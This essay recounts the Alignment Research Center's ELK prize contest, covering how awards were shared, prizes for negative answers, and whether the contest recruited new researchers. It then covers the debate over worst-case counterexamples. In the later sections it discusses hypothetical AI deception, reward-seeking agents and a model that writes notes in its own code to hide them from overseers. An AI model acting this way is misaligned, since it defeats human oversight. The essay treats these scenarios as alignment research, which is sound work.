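ARC had to decide whether its existing counterexamples defeated each entry, so it was judging its own moves as the breaker. It admitted that its judgments were rough and didn't plan to correct mistakes, so an entrant who thought ARC had misapplied a counterexample could argue in the comments, as P did, but couldn't expect a different award.

ARC warned that not winning a prize "isn't a consistent signal about the value of a proposal", because many entries with interesting ideas did not get past every listed counterexample. If each award went to a single proposal, 141 of the 197 proposals received nothing.

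### Dalrymple's transfer to Viteri

Dalrymple, who had received a retroactive award of $5,000, thought Scott Viteri deserved part of the credit. In a comment under the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) first-round results, Dalrymple estimated that the winning idea would have been about half as likely without an earlier comment by Viteri. Dalrymple had therefore suggested that ARC give Viteri 25% of the award, based on the Shapley value.

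The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing what a group earns. Each member receives the amount they add when they join the group, averaged over every order in which the members could join.

The group here is Viteri and Dalrymple, who together earned the full $5,000 award. Viteri's comment would have won nothing by itself. Without the comment, Dalrymple would have been half as likely to have the idea, so Dalrymple's expected award alone is $2,500.

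| Order of joining | Viteri adds | Dalrymple adds |
|---|---|---|
| Viteri, then Dalrymple | $0 | $5,000 |
| Dalrymple, then Viteri | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Average | $1,250 | $3,750 |

Viteri's $1,250 is 25% of the award. Dalrymple believed that ARC had made the transfer but didn't say so with certainty.

The calculation depends on two guesses. Let d be the fraction of the joint value that Dalrymple would have produced alone, and c the fraction that Viteri would have produced alone. Viteri's share is then

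(1 − d + c) / 2

With d = 0.5 and c = 0, this gives 25%. If Viteri had had a one-in-five chance of reaching the idea alone, the share would have been 35%. Such a chance is plausible, since Viteri won $10,000 in the first round for a full proposal.

Viteri's comment helped Dalrymple build something, so the credit was divided between two builders. The same formula would work for a breaker. Suppose someone posts a counterexample, and a builder who reads it finds a winning strategy that they would otherwise have had only a 20% chance of finding. If the counterexample is worth nothing by itself, the breaker's share is 40%, or $2,000 of a $5,000 prize. ARC had no rule for such payments, so they depended on a winner volunteering to share the prize.

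### Prizes that pay for a negative answer

Other prizes in alignment theory have paid for negative answers directly. ARC itself offered one in 2023, and the researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell offered two smaller ones in 2025.

| Prize | Positive answer | Negative answer |
|---|---|---|
| ELK contest | $5,000 or more for a strategy that required a new counterexample | Nothing separate, but it could raise the award for a proposal |
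| Matrix completion | $5,000 for a fast algorithm | $5,000 for a proof that no such algorithm exists |
| Natural latents | $500 for a proof | Part of the $500, at the sponsors' discretion |

ARC's different terms for the ELK and matrix prizes make sense given what it needed. It already had a counterexample to every ELK strategy it knew, so paying for more would have gained it little, whereas a strategy that withstood all the known counterexamples was rare. ARC didn't know the answers to the matrix problems, and those questions were precise enough for a negative proof to settle them, while a counterexample in ELK rules out only the strategies it applies to.

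**Matrix completion.** Christiano set out the terms in *Prizes for matrix completion problems* (May 2023). Both problems concern positive semidefinite (PSD) matrices. A symmetric matrix B is PSD if vᵀBv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Every table of correlations has this property, which limits how its entries can combine. If x and y have a correlation of 0.9, and so do y and z, then the correlation between x and z must be between 0.62 and 1, so a table missing that third entry can't be completed with a zero.

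In the first problem, an algorithm receives m entries of an n × n matrix, including the diagonal, and has to decide whether the missing entries can be filled in to make the matrix PSD, in time roughly proportional to nm. In the second problem, the algorithm receives a matrix A and has to find, equally fast, a PSD matrix that agrees with AAᵀ in m given entries.

ARC offered $5,000 for each problem, whether the solution was an algorithm or a lower bound. A lower bound could rely on any hardness assumption from the literature. For the first problem, entrants could win by proving that the task was at least as hard as multiplying two full matrices or testing whether a full matrix is positive semidefinite. ARC also offered smaller prizes for partial progress, including anything that helped ARC realize it should give up.

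One reader quickly claimed that the first problem was very likely NP-hard, citing a published result about completions of limited rank. After reading the proof more closely, the reader withdrew the claim because the technique doesn't work when the completion can have full rank. An argument about a far-fetched possible world in ELK would be hard to settle that cleanly.

No one solved either problem. In the Alignment Research Center's *Matrix completion prize results*, ARC announced three awards of $500:

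- Elad Hazan, for solving a related problem and pointing ARC to a paper
- Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos, for an analysis posted as a comment
- Shalev Ben-David, for reducing the problem to computing a quantity called the gamma-2 norm

Bagchi and Stavrianos had given a reason to expect failure. ARC wanted the running time to grow only with log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error. An algorithm that tries filling every gap with zeros has to determine whether the resulting sparse matrix has a negative eigenvalue. The usual methods that exploit sparsity are much slower, taking time that grows with a power of 1/ε. For an error of one in a million, log(1/ε) is about 14, while even the square root of 1/ε is 1,000. They added that this suggested the problem was hard but didn't prove it. ARC had paid for an informal negative argument in a comment, the same kind of contribution that several people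 had made to the ELK thread without pay.

Christiano came to strongly suspect that the first problem was unsolvable as stated. He loosened the requirement for an algorithm and said that a lower bound was "still fair game", but advised people not to start work on it. ARC concluded that it probably hadn't overlooked a simple solution.

ARC also relaxed its goal. It had wanted a method of estimating vᵀAAᵀv, a quantity that can't be negative, whose estimates would be non-negative for every v at once. It now asked only that the estimate for a particular v be non-negative once the method had considered a proof for that v. In a related result, Eric Neyman had proved that unless the complexity classes P and PP are equal, no fast estimator can meet ARC's other requirements and also give a non-negative estimate whenever it has a proof that a function is never negative.

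Wentworth and Lorell study natural latents, which are variables that capture what two observations have in common. If the observations are two batches of 500 rolls of the same biased die, the bias is a natural latent. Either batch is enough to estimate it, and someone who knows the bias learns nothing more about one batch from the other. A natural latent is "deterministic" if each batch alone also almost completely determines it. The first digits of the bias meet this condition, but the later digits don't. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever an approximate natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists whose error is only a small multiple of the approximate one's.

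They offered $500 for a proof and said that they might pay a fraction of it for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out similar conjectures. The second bounty had similar terms and was for a related conjecture about a variable containing all the information that two observations share. It also allowed them to divide the money among people who had posted important intermediate steps, according to their contributions. Dalrymple had voluntarily arranged a similar division.

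Grisha Pochuev later posted a counterexample to the second conjecture. In it, one observation is a random string of n bits, and the other reveals the whole string except in rare cases when it reveals nothing. Pochuev argued that no fixed multiple of the original error is enough for strings of every length, and asked the sponsors to assess the argument under their provision for counterexamples.

The terms didn't cover the most useful break on the first conjecture. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced that they had proved the conjecture themselves and would keep the $500. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, who had been planning to try for the bounty, decided to study the proof instead. As they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days checking it. The proof turns any natural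 latent into a deterministic one through a series of steps, each supposed to multiply the error by a small factor at most. With Lorell's help, Gillen and Harwood found cases where one step increases the error without limit.

Wentworth and Lorell withdrew their claim and credited Gillen and Harwood by name. Gillen and Harwood had refuted only the proof, and they still thought the conjecture was true because the largest ratio of errors they could find was about 1.82. They acknowledge funding for Harwood's share of the work from the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, but mention no bounty. In 2026, Lorell used language models to prove the conjecture in a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. The flawed proof had given an upper bound of 9 on the ratio. The new proof gave 1,771, which other contributors have since lowered to 96.

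## Whether the contest brought in new researchers

When Karnofsky urged people to enter the contest, he wrote that it existed mostly to find researchers the Alignment Research Center (ARC) might hire. ARC was about a year old and, according to its *ARC is hiring!* (2022), had two research staff, Christiano and Xu, and wanted one or two more early that year. Applicants didn't need a research background. ARC mainly wanted people who were excited about proposing algorithms and counterexamples like those in its report, and anyone could try the contest to find out whether they were.

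Karnofsky said ARC was worried that good candidates were "selecting themselves out" because they overestimated the experience they needed. He thought a general technical background was probably very important for getting a job there, but that a background in alignment wasn't. The field was so young that entrants had little earlier research to catch up on.

Karnofsky also wanted entries from people who would never work at ARC. He thought that people who fund alignment research or recruit others into it would do so better after trying the work themselves. This makes the contest harder to judge, because such a person could benefit as he hoped without appearing in a count of new researchers.

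### Hours, pay and fit

One reader asked Karnofsky whether an entry would take hours, days or weeks. Karnofsky, who has almost no formal technical education, said he had spent 20–30 hours on his, including time spent thinking on walks. The $15,000 he would have won comes to $500–750 an hour.

A coauthor of the ELK report who didn't work at ARC gave a more cautious estimate. Starting with the finished report, this person would have needed about 20 hours, half to understand it and reach a rough idea and half to work the idea out, for about an even chance of winning $5,000. That averages $125 an hour, not counting the chance of a larger prize.

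Most entrants did worse, since most proposals won nothing. The $274,000 averages about $1,390 for each of the 197 proposals, or $46–70 an hour if a typical proposal took as long as Karnofsky's work did. ARC was offering its interns $15,000 a month at the time, or about $87 an hour for a 40-hour week.

An ARC researcher said that someone with a degree in mathematics or computer science but no experience in alignment would be a "pretty good fit" for the field if they produced a decent proposal after about 30 hours. They would spend 10 hours on the report, 10 on clearing up confusions and 10 on the proposal itself. Someone who had already thought a lot about alignment should need 2–8 hours, and many existing researchers less than one. These estimates roughly match the account of one experienced researcher, who spent about five hours getting to know the report and then an hour coming up with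 a version of the hypothetical-sensors proposal and a counterexample to it.

The ARC researcher added that producing a proposal quickly is a good sign, but that someone who doesn't might still be a good researcher. An entrant could easily draw the wrong conclusion from failing. In a comment under the Alignment Research Center's first-round results, one entrant described spending a lot of time on apparent dead ends and wondered whether this reflected on their fitness for the field, though they had also learned some basics of machine learning.

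Some people did hold back in the way ARC feared. A machine learning engineer with about seven years' experience thought of two strategies in two hours but hesitated to submit them. The ideas had come so easily that the engineer suspected a misunderstanding and didn't want to waste ARC's time. ARC replied that it would like to see them.

One recipient of a retroactive award, who had been on LessWrong for about a month, wrote under ARC's announcement that the award made them want to try harder at ELK. But they had made their proposal before the contest opened, so their interest began with the report.

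### Where the winners came from

The Alignment Research Center named 34 people in its two lists of winners. Only 32 of them can help show whether the contest brought in new researchers, because P is anonymous and Karnofsky couldn't accept a prize.

Jacob Hilton is the clearest case of a winner who later worked at ARC, but he was already in the field. The computer science bibliography dblp lists him as an author of the 2021 papers that introduced TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common human falsehoods, and WebGPT, a model that answers questions using a web browser. *AI Safety Concepts Writeup* describes him as an OpenAI researcher who had since moved to ARC to work on ELK. *Jacob Hilton*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, gives his title as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced that he was becoming executive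 director himself and that Hilton would stay as vice-president of research.

If the contest led to this hire, it served the purpose Karnofsky described. The hire brought ARC a future leader without adding anyone to the field as a whole.

Sam Marks, who won the largest first-round award, is more likely to have been a newcomer. In *Samuel Marks*, Marks describes completing a Harvard PhD on p-adic Hodge theory, a branch of pure mathematics, in May 2023 and then studying the inner workings of language models as a postdoc. According to MATS's *Sam Marks*, Marks joined the programme in summer 2022 and now leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, which works on honesty and on auditing models for misalignment.

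Marks therefore won the prize several months before the training programme and more than a year before finishing the PhD. Marks, a mathematician, entered within two weeks of the contest's opening and so was probably already interested in alignment, though the contest may still have drawn Marks into the field.

Dmitrii Krasheninnikov had more experience. Krasheninnikov worked with UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI before starting a PhD on AI safety at Cambridge.

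Scott Viteri is harder to classify as a new researcher. In *Scott Viteri*, Viteri describes a background in AI and programming languages and a project to train a model that bridges the worldviews of two different intelligences. Stanford's *Our People* lists Viteri as a PhD candidate working on "AI alignment via ontology maps". Open Philanthropy granted $153,820 for work by Viteri and Professor Clark Barrett (*Stanford University AI Alignment Research Barrett and Viteri*).

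This project is so close to ARC's problem of ontology mismatch that ELK may well have influenced it. But the contest can't have introduced Viteri to ELK, because the comment that helped Dalrymple came before the contest opened. The same is true of two other winners, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell, who had already made the proposals that earned them retroactive awards.

Several winners had been in the field for years. Carl Shulman had long written about the risks of AI. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2019), in *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*, gave Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant a joint first prize for earlier work. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which set up MATS, also recruited winners as mentors, and it probably would not have asked beginners to supervise other people's research. It listed Beth Barnes by May 2022 and had added Victoria Krakovna by October.

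| Winner | When the contest opened | Later role |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Hilton | In the field, at OpenAI | Vice-president of research at ARC |
| Sam Marks | New, studying pure mathematics | Leader of a safety team at Anthropic |
| Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | In the field | PhD student in AI safety at Cambridge |
| Scott Viteri | Unclear | PhD candidate in alignment at Stanford |
| Abram Demski | In the field | Alignment researcher |
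| Beth Barnes | In the field | MATS mentor |
| Victoria Krakovna | In the field | MATS mentor |

With Shulman, seven of the 32 winners (22%) have been classified, six as already in the field and one as new. The other 25, including Viteri, Adam Jermyn and Hoagy Cunningham, could belong to either group, so newcomers could make up anything from 3% to 81% of the winners. Being unclassified doesn't suggest that someone left the field. The seven are a poor guide to the rest because well-known researchers are the easiest to classify.

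Even a complete list wouldn't show whether the contest changed anyone's career, because ARC gave prizes to people who were good at this kind of research, and they were more likely than most to end up doing it anyway. It would be fairer to compare entrants who barely won $5,000 with those who barely missed it and received honorable mentions, but ARC didn't name the second group. The comparison would also measure only the effect of winning, so someone who entered, lost and still became an alignment researcher would count against the contest.

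### Two reviews of the report

One person who later reviewed the ELK report on LessWrong had entered the contest shortly after moving to Berkeley to learn about AI safety. The reviewer recalled that ELK was one of the main topics of conversation there in January and February 2022. People discussed their training strategies over lunch and dinner, and some went on weekend retreats devoted to the problem. Many junior researchers used it to find out for the first time whether theoretical work suited them.

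The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500. The lower figure is easy to believe, since the first 30 proposals came from 25 people, and at that rate all 197 would have come from about 164. The higher figure depends on how many people read the report or talked about it without entering.

The reviewer also described a friend, Tamera, who came to Berkeley to work on ELK with them. She got to know the local AI safety community, moved there to build her technical skills, and became a research resident at Anthropic. The reviewer thought ELK had greatly sped up her entry into the field, but didn't know whether she would have come to Berkeley without it. Forethought's *Tamera Lanham* is probably about her. It profiles a visiting scholar with a biochemistry degree who used to work on Anthropic's alignment team.

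She isn't among the named winners, so a count of winners' careers would miss her. But people who tried ELK and then lost interest in alignment are unlikely to write reviews of the report, so such testimony mostly comes from people for whom it went well.

The reviewer's main complaints, besides an objection to worst-case reasoning, were about how ELK shaped the people it attracted. The report was long and dense and didn't explain how ELK fitted into a broader plan. Newcomers asked whether ELK was the whole alignment problem, and whether the reporter would itself have to be superintelligent and therefore need aligning too. The reviewer was also sympathetic to the argument that so much attention to one problem may have reduced independent thinking. The similarity of the contest entries is at most weak evidence for this.

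The other reviewer considered the report one of the most important posts of 2021 for the growth of the AI safety community, and praised it for getting many people to think about the same thing at the same time. The reviewer mentions a large amount of follow-up work on LessWrong but names nobody who joined the field because of ELK. The review is much better evidence that ELK was influential than that the contest recruited anyone.

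### Training programmes

According to the first reviewer, several other efforts to bring people into the field were expanding at about the same time. One was MATS (ML Alignment Theory Scholars), which SERI had started before the name ELK was public. In *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, ozhang, evhub and Victor W (2021) reported on 5 December that a trial had been running for six weeks. The trial began in late October, about a month before the coauthor from outside ARC started writing the ELK report.

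SERI's next round paired participants with established researchers and wasn't built around ELK either. Applicants answered questions specific to the mentor they wanted to work with. The summer 2022 round, the first at full scale, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors and ran for five weeks online and eight weeks in Berkeley.

The ELK contest and MATS had people in common. Barnes won a prize in the contest and then served as a MATS mentor, and ARC was one of the organizations that supplied mentors that summer. Marks went from the contest to MATS within months, so even for the best example of a newcomer, it is impossible to say which of the two mattered more. The contest might have given Marks the confidence to apply, or Marks might have applied anyway.

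### The earlier alignment prize

Christiano had earlier funded a contest that struggled to attract newcomers, the AI Alignment Prize of 2017–2019, which drew fewer entries in every round. One participant commented under the last results that the winners all seemed either to work on alignment full-time or to have enough financial support to concentrate on it.

Several people had the impression that the prize mostly rewarded work that would have happened anyway, and one had stopped thinking about entering for that reason. One winner said this wasn't true of them. They had been researching molecule design and finishing their coursework, and had developed their idea in their spare time, probably for 5–10 hours a week.

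Another participant suggested that about 30 people who wouldn't otherwise have tried alignment research entered early on and then became discouraged, because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could produce. The figure is the difference between the 40 entries in the first round and the 10 in the last, so it's a guess about who stopped entering. The odds of winning didn't get worse for those who left, since by LessWrong's count the ratio of winners to entries rose from 15% in the first round (six winners) to 40% in the last (four winners).

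One entrant said that without the prize they would probably have delayed an essay on their research agenda, or never written it, because they usually avoided publishing anything without substantial theorems. This person already had a research agenda, so the prize changed what an existing researcher published.

One of the organizers concluded that nobody would do good AI safety work just for a chance at $5,000. That was the minimum prize in the ELK contest, which attracted 197 proposals, so the conclusion seems too pessimistic, at least about people's willingness to enter. ARC's promise to pay everyone who met its standard probably helped, as did the chance of a job.

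ARC held its contest only once, and it is less clear that a second one would have attracted as many entries. Nearly four-fifths of the entries to the earlier prize came in its first two rounds, and the organizer attributed this early interest to novelty.

A defender of the earlier prize argued that a contest needs more than a year to bring in new people. At first, established researchers will win most of the money for work they would have done anyway. Promising outsiders will work to catch up only once they see that the prizes will continue. If that's right, a six-week contest mostly reaches people who could already write a proposal after a few days' work.

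### Doubts about a larger prize

In autumn 2022, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, considered whether to help set up an alignment contest with prizes of tens of millions of dollars or more. Its investigator spent about 16 hours on the question and mildly favoured such a contest, provided the organizers ran it especially well.

The investigator estimated the benefits of an alignment prize by starting from the Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million for each of seven famous problems in mathematics. One of them, P versus NP, had supposedly attracted about a million hours of work, so the investigator assumed seven million hours for all seven over roughly 20 years. An alignment prize one-fortieth as attractive would bring in about 175,000 hours. By the investigator's rough count, people had spent 3.1 million hours on AI safety since 2000, so the prize would add between 5% and 6%.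 A $100 million prize would cost about $570 per hour of work, and a $1 billion prize about $5,700.

The ELK contest looks cheap by comparison. If each of the 197 proposals took 20–30 hours, ARC paid $46–70 an hour for roughly 4,000–6,000 hours of work, or two to three years of one person's time. The hours per proposal are a guess based on a couple of people's estimates, but they would have to be eight times too high for the cost to reach $570 an hour.

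The hours entrants spend on a contest are worth paying for only if they wouldn't have spent them on alignment anyway. The investigator wasn't sure who would enter a large alignment contest but wouldn't otherwise do alignment research. A colleague added that unless a large proportion of participants were new to the field, the prize would mainly redirect existing work towards the chosen problems. The colleague also doubted that money would attract the best people, who probably earn well already and would have to interrupt their current work.

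The first of these problems probably affected ARC's contest, since Krakovna, Shulman and other established researchers spent some of their time on ELK. ARC may not have minded, because an experienced researcher might supply a new idea in an hour.

Xu raised a different concern. Participants need to know what a winning entry requires, and the approval of five alignment researchers isn't a clear enough standard. ARC's published counterexamples were clearer, but outsiders still had to trust ARC's judgment before giving up 20 or 30 hours.

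Evidence from other fields doesn't settle much, because a broader Rethink Priorities review of innovation prizes found relatively little published research on contests that, like ARC's, set their criteria in advance. The investigation of alignment prizes also raised the possibility that high salaries would work better, since a salary buys roughly full-time work while a prize may buy ten hours of optional attention. ARC had less need to choose between the two because it was hiring while the contest ran and could offer a full-time job to an entrant who did well.

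## The dispute over worst-case counterexamples

ARC could reject a contest entry for failing in a single possible world, however unlikely that world was. Some critics think this rule excludes approaches that would work in practice. Others think the dangers on ARC's list aren't the ones that matter most.

### Rewarding an agent for approaching a diamond

Alex Turner raised the first of these complaints in the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski's post about the game. Whenever the builder accepts a counterexample, every later proposal has to work in a world where that danger is real. Turner argued that after enough rounds, researchers end up in "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and may lose touch with the actual problem.

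Turner's example is a neural network that has learned by predicting data and imitating people. Its trainers then reward it for approaching a diamond, but not for approaching other objects. A breaker would point out that an agent that wants the reward itself behaves just like one that wants diamonds, so the training can't distinguish between them.

Turner conjectured that the network would start with a concept of diamonds and some general knowledge of how AI training works, but without a detailed model of its own training. The first updates might therefore tie its motivation to diamonds. Once wanting diamonds reliably earned the reward, training would do little to strengthen other motivations, and a desire for the reward itself might never develop.

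Turner admitted that this argument might fail, but it depends on facts about how networks learn, some of which researchers can investigate now. They could find the concepts behind such an agent's early decisions and watch which ones the rewards strengthen. In Turner's experience, people using the builder-breaker method tended to conclude that basic reinforcement learning won't work, without asking which training setups would lead an agent to model its own feedback.

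Demski thought the game already allowed for this. A builder can reply that a counterexample is improbable, and if the reply depends on a testable assumption, the next move can be to test it. Demski compared the game to searching a tree of ideas. A counterexample makes one branch look less promising, but researchers should return to it if they get stuck elsewhere. Players may forget this and treat every counterexample as conclusive, but Demski was inclined to blame the players rather than the game.

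Turner agreed that the criticism applied to the game as people had seemed to play it, not to the ideal version. This concession helps Demski more than it helps ARC, because Demski was defending a game in which the builder may argue from probabilities. Christiano and colleagues reject any strategy that fails in a consistent test case, "regardless of how likely that is". Under their rule, Turner's argument would save the simple approach only if it showed that training couldn't produce the reward-seeking agent.

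The two still disagreed about experiments. Demski admitted to a bias against them, doubting that tests on today's systems reveal much about far more capable ones. He worried that a large enough network might contain a small part that seeks reward and a part that seeks diamonds before training begins, and that training would then have to favour the right one. Turner expected training to build simple features first, and objected that the same worry would count against every loss function, even a perfect one.

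Demski said that a simplicity measure would basically solve the problem if it reliably ruled out networks that model their own training, but he knew of none. The simplest program that fits a lot of data from our universe may well contain a model of the universe, including the training process. The contest entrants had faced much the same difficulty in looking for a regularizer that favours the direct translator.

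### Ranking proposals by probability

The contest entrant who later reviewed the ELK report on LessWrong found it strange that one counterexample could defeat a proposal. The reviewer thought researchers should aim to reduce the chance of catastrophe as much as possible and rank proposals by how much they help. The reviewer asked whether ARC ever thought in these terms, for instance that a strategy made an honest reporter 2% more likely. The reviewer also asked what would make ARC stop focusing on the worst case, such as learning that human-level AI was two years away.

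ARC had already answered part of this in the comments on its report. A reader of a draft asked how likely each regularizer was to help, particularly in worlds where the others had failed. ARC replied that its method wasn't well suited to such questions. If it gave up on the worst case, it would switch to messier reasoning that relied much more on experiments. Its theoretical work would still provide possible algorithms and known difficulties for that effort, even if the worst-case problem turned out to be impossible.

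ARC starts with the worst case mainly because a strategy may stop working as AI improves. A method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could work well up to human level and fail soon afterwards. Christiano and colleagues worry that clear warnings would come late and leave too little time to develop a replacement, especially if progress is fast. They want a strategy that works however large the models become and whatever they learn.

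A strategy that works even in the worst case wouldn't depend on a forecast. As Christiano points out in *My research methodology*, whether most ways of preventing misalignment work depends on what neural networks learn, how they generalize and how they change with size. Researchers who rank strategies by their chance of success have to estimate all of this for models that nobody has built yet, but they can reject a strategy in the builder-breaker game with just one consistent description of how it could fail.

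Counterexamples give theorists a feedback loop. If one researcher gives a strategy a 60% chance of working and another gives it 80%, they may have no way to settle the matter on paper. A disagreement about a counterexample is easier to work through because they can ask for more details. The builder also learns from the counterexample exactly what the next strategy has to handle.

Critics usually complain that the models in these descriptions are far too simple, because no real network will just simulate physics or apply rules of logic. Christiano expects real networks to do similar things among many others, and he hasn't seen an alignment method that works because a model is messy. He argues that a bigger, messier model is more likely to have some part that is easy to understand, but less likely to be easy to understand throughout.

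This is a good argument against relying on messiness, but real networks may also have regularities that would help. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) concedes that it may miss strategies that exploit them. For example, one of its counterexamples rules out reporters that read a fixed set of activations, on the grounds that the predictor might store its knowledge in an unpredictable order. If real predictors keep each kind of fact in a stable place, ARC will have rejected a strategy that works.

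Whether the worst case is a reasonable target also depends on what kind of engineering problem alignment is. In the comments on his post, Christiano compared a misaligned AI to a program for unzipping files that lets a malicious file record the user's keystrokes. Careless programmers often produce such flaws, but he thinks it should be possible to write the program so that no file can do this. He doesn't have the same intuition about bridges, and asked why it should be possible to design one that stands up even in the worst case. If alignment is more like building bridges, the sensible standard is to handle the conditions engineers expect, with a margin for error.

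### The sharp left turn

Turner thought researchers were giving too much weight to speculative dangers. In 2022, Soares argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* that most of the field was neglecting a central danger, which Soares calls the sharp left turn. In this scenario, an AI's abilities begin to extend rapidly to many new areas, but the training that made it behave well doesn't carry over in the same way. Soares compares this to human evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced a species that invented birth control.

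Soares discusses ELK through an imaginary conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose plans drew heavily on Christiano's, and warns that the imaginary speaker may misrepresent the real one. In the plan they discuss, a reporter reveals the first signs of deception while the AI is still in training, so that further training can remove them. Soares sees several ways for this to fail:

- The AI may gain its new abilities from something other than gradient descent, much as people gained technology through culture and not through their genes. Gradient descent might then be unable to correct it quickly.
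- The AI's concepts may suddenly become unreadable to the reporter. A scientist who had learned to decode the visual cortex of mammals would be poorly prepared for a mammal that took up abstract mathematics.
- A reporter that did keep up would have to be very capable itself, and its designers would need some way to keep it honest through the same change.

Soares concluded that the plan mostly assumes the hard problem away.

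Christiano replied in a long comment that ARC already looks for ways an AI's abilities could extend far beyond its training, such as longer chains of logical deduction or learning by trial and error after deployment. He said ARC then checks whether a proposed solution would extend with them, and adds any gap to its list of problems.

Christiano also discussed several ways an AI could improve without gradient descent. If it ran a search of its own, training would have to teach it to align that search, and learning to do so would have to be nearly as easy as learning an unaligned search. Habits of thought might also compete inside the AI, and those that gained influence could take over even though the AI never predicted that they would work well. He thought this case might be trickier. If the AI invented dangerous new algorithms, he hoped that an AI aligned up to that point would recognise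 the danger and work on it, as people would. He saw real problems in these cases but nothing that ruled out ARC's approach.

ARC plans to handle the unreadable concepts by updating the reporter along with the AI. It assumes an honest reporter before a single step of gradient descent and looks for a way to find an honest one after that step. Christiano therefore thought Soares was either repeating the point about other sources of ability or just saying that ELK might be impossible to solve. Soares had claimed a counterexample without supplying the test case that the game calls for, and Christiano wanted a description of what the AI would be computing when the reporter failed.

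One commenter thought this demand was unfair, because describing the problem concretely may be the hardest part of solving it. Researchers who work only on failures they can describe will neglect the rest. The commenter compared such researchers to people who claim to have no idea whether an updated vaccine works until a large clinical trial is over.

Christiano replied that a concrete story doesn't have to be formal. He argued that cryptographers who know an eavesdropper can intercept and alter messages should fix that weakness, even if someone tells them the real difficulty is that security is hard. He accepted that his method would have a serious problem if there were a good argument that alignment plans will fail and nobody could turn it into a concrete story, but he hadn't seen such an argument.

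A different commenter came closer to giving him a test case by describing a language model with fixed parameters that keeps notes on its hypotheses, tests them, and writes better instructions for itself. The whole system becomes more capable without any gradient descent and surpasses any overseer whose parameters are also fixed. The commenter didn't think this was particularly likely, but ARC's rule doesn't require a counterexample to be likely.

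This makes Soares's point about other sources of ability much more precise, though it isn't yet a full counterexample to ELK. The model has to read its notes to use them, so the builder can ask why a reporter with access to its internal state couldn't report what it had read. The commenter suggests the model might write in a code of its own. That would hide the notes from people, but the breaker would still have to explain why the reporter couldn't translate them.

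Soares and Greenblatt had earlier tried to find a conditional statement that both sides could accept. The statement was roughly that Christiano's family of plans offers little hope under certain conditions, including that early advanced AIs gain significant abilities from something other than more gradient descent. Greenblatt tentatively agreed, but Christiano didn't. Someone who replied to Soares's account of the discussion accepted only that the specific plan would be much less likely to work, and still thought work on its parts was a good bet.

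### A strategy that fails in 5% of worlds

A made-up example illustrates the difference between the two rules. Suppose researchers can describe 100 plausible worlds that they consider equally likely. Without a safeguard, the AI causes a catastrophe in 40 of them. Strategy A reduces this to 5 and strategy B to 20.

| Option | Worlds that end in catastrophe | Worst-case rule | Rank by probability |
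|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 5 | Reject | 1 |
| Strategy B | 20 | Reject | 2 |
| No safeguard | 40 | Reject | 3 |

If the designers are going to switch the AI on next week, they should use strategy A. They can't choose using the worst-case rule, because all three options get the same result under it. This is the case the reviewer describes, in which human-level AI is close, and ranking the options clearly works better here.

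Researchers with more time face a different choice, because they can look for something better and still fall back on strategy A. Suppose they can spend a year either improving it, so that it fails in only 3 worlds, or searching for a strategy that never fails. If the search succeeds with probability p, the expected number of failures is

5 × (1 − p)

This is less than 3 only if p is above 40%. If a year of improvements would reduce the failures only from 5 to 4.5, the search is worthwhile whenever p is above 10%. The worst-case rule is therefore more useful for choosing a research problem when the best known strategy is hard to improve and a complete solution seems within reach. Christiano gave a 25–50% chance of ever finding a worst-case strategy for alignment as a whole, so the chance in any particular year must be lower.

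The 5% also has two possible meanings. It may describe uncertainty about a single fact, such as how neural networks store knowledge. Strategy A then either works for every model or fails for every model, and the total risk remains 5%. But if each new generation of models brings a separate 5% risk, the chance of at least one failure in ten generations is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

ARC's fear that strategies will break as models improve is closer to this second case. In that case, a strategy that looks excellent for current models may not stay reliable for long, and learning exactly how it fails is more useful than knowing that it ranks highly.

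The number may also be wrong. Demski notes that an improbable counterexample can make it obvious that the breaker could find many more like it. If a strategy can fail in 50 independent ways, each with a 1% chance, the total risk is about 39%, even though the builder could dismiss each one as unlikely. Soares would add that the most important worlds may be missing from the list of 100. Neither rule deals with that, because a breaker can't use a world nobody has described and a ranking gives it no weight.

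Counterexamples can also improve a ranking. Suppose two reporters each miss tampering in 5 of the 100 worlds. Using both gains nothing if they fail in the same 5, but if their failures have no world in common, at least one of them detects the tampering in every world. Their individual success rates are the same either way, so designers need to know where each reporter fails, which is what a breaker tries to find out. In its reply to the draft's reader, ARC gave this kind of combination as its main reason for wanting more techniques, even imperfect ones.

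ARC has since made more use of probabilities. A researcher at ARC, writing in a personal capacity, describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. But the estimates depend on explanations of the model's behaviour, and for these to work in the worst case, ARC still needs every possible behaviour to have an explanation. A single behaviour without one could be an obstacle to the whole approach.

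## Experiments on the same problem

Turner wanted researchers to test their assumptions on real networks, but it isn't obvious how to do this for ELK. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes a two-week visit to ARC in 2025 by someone with a background in statistical physics. The visitor had known ARC only through ELK, which "made sense from a philosophical point of view", but had trouble thinking of concrete experiments to run on current models. Several groups had run such experiments by 2025, but the visitor had mostly stopped following AI safety after 2022, which may partly explain the difficulty. ARC had meanwhile moved on to targets it can measure.

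Experiments are harder to set up than the builder-breaker game, where the breaker can simply stipulate that the predictor knows the diamond is gone. An experimenter needs a network that knows something it doesn't report, evidence that it knows, and the right answers for scoring each method. Most experimenters therefore choose questions that people can answer and hide the answers from the method they are testing.

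### Contrast-consistent search and its refutation

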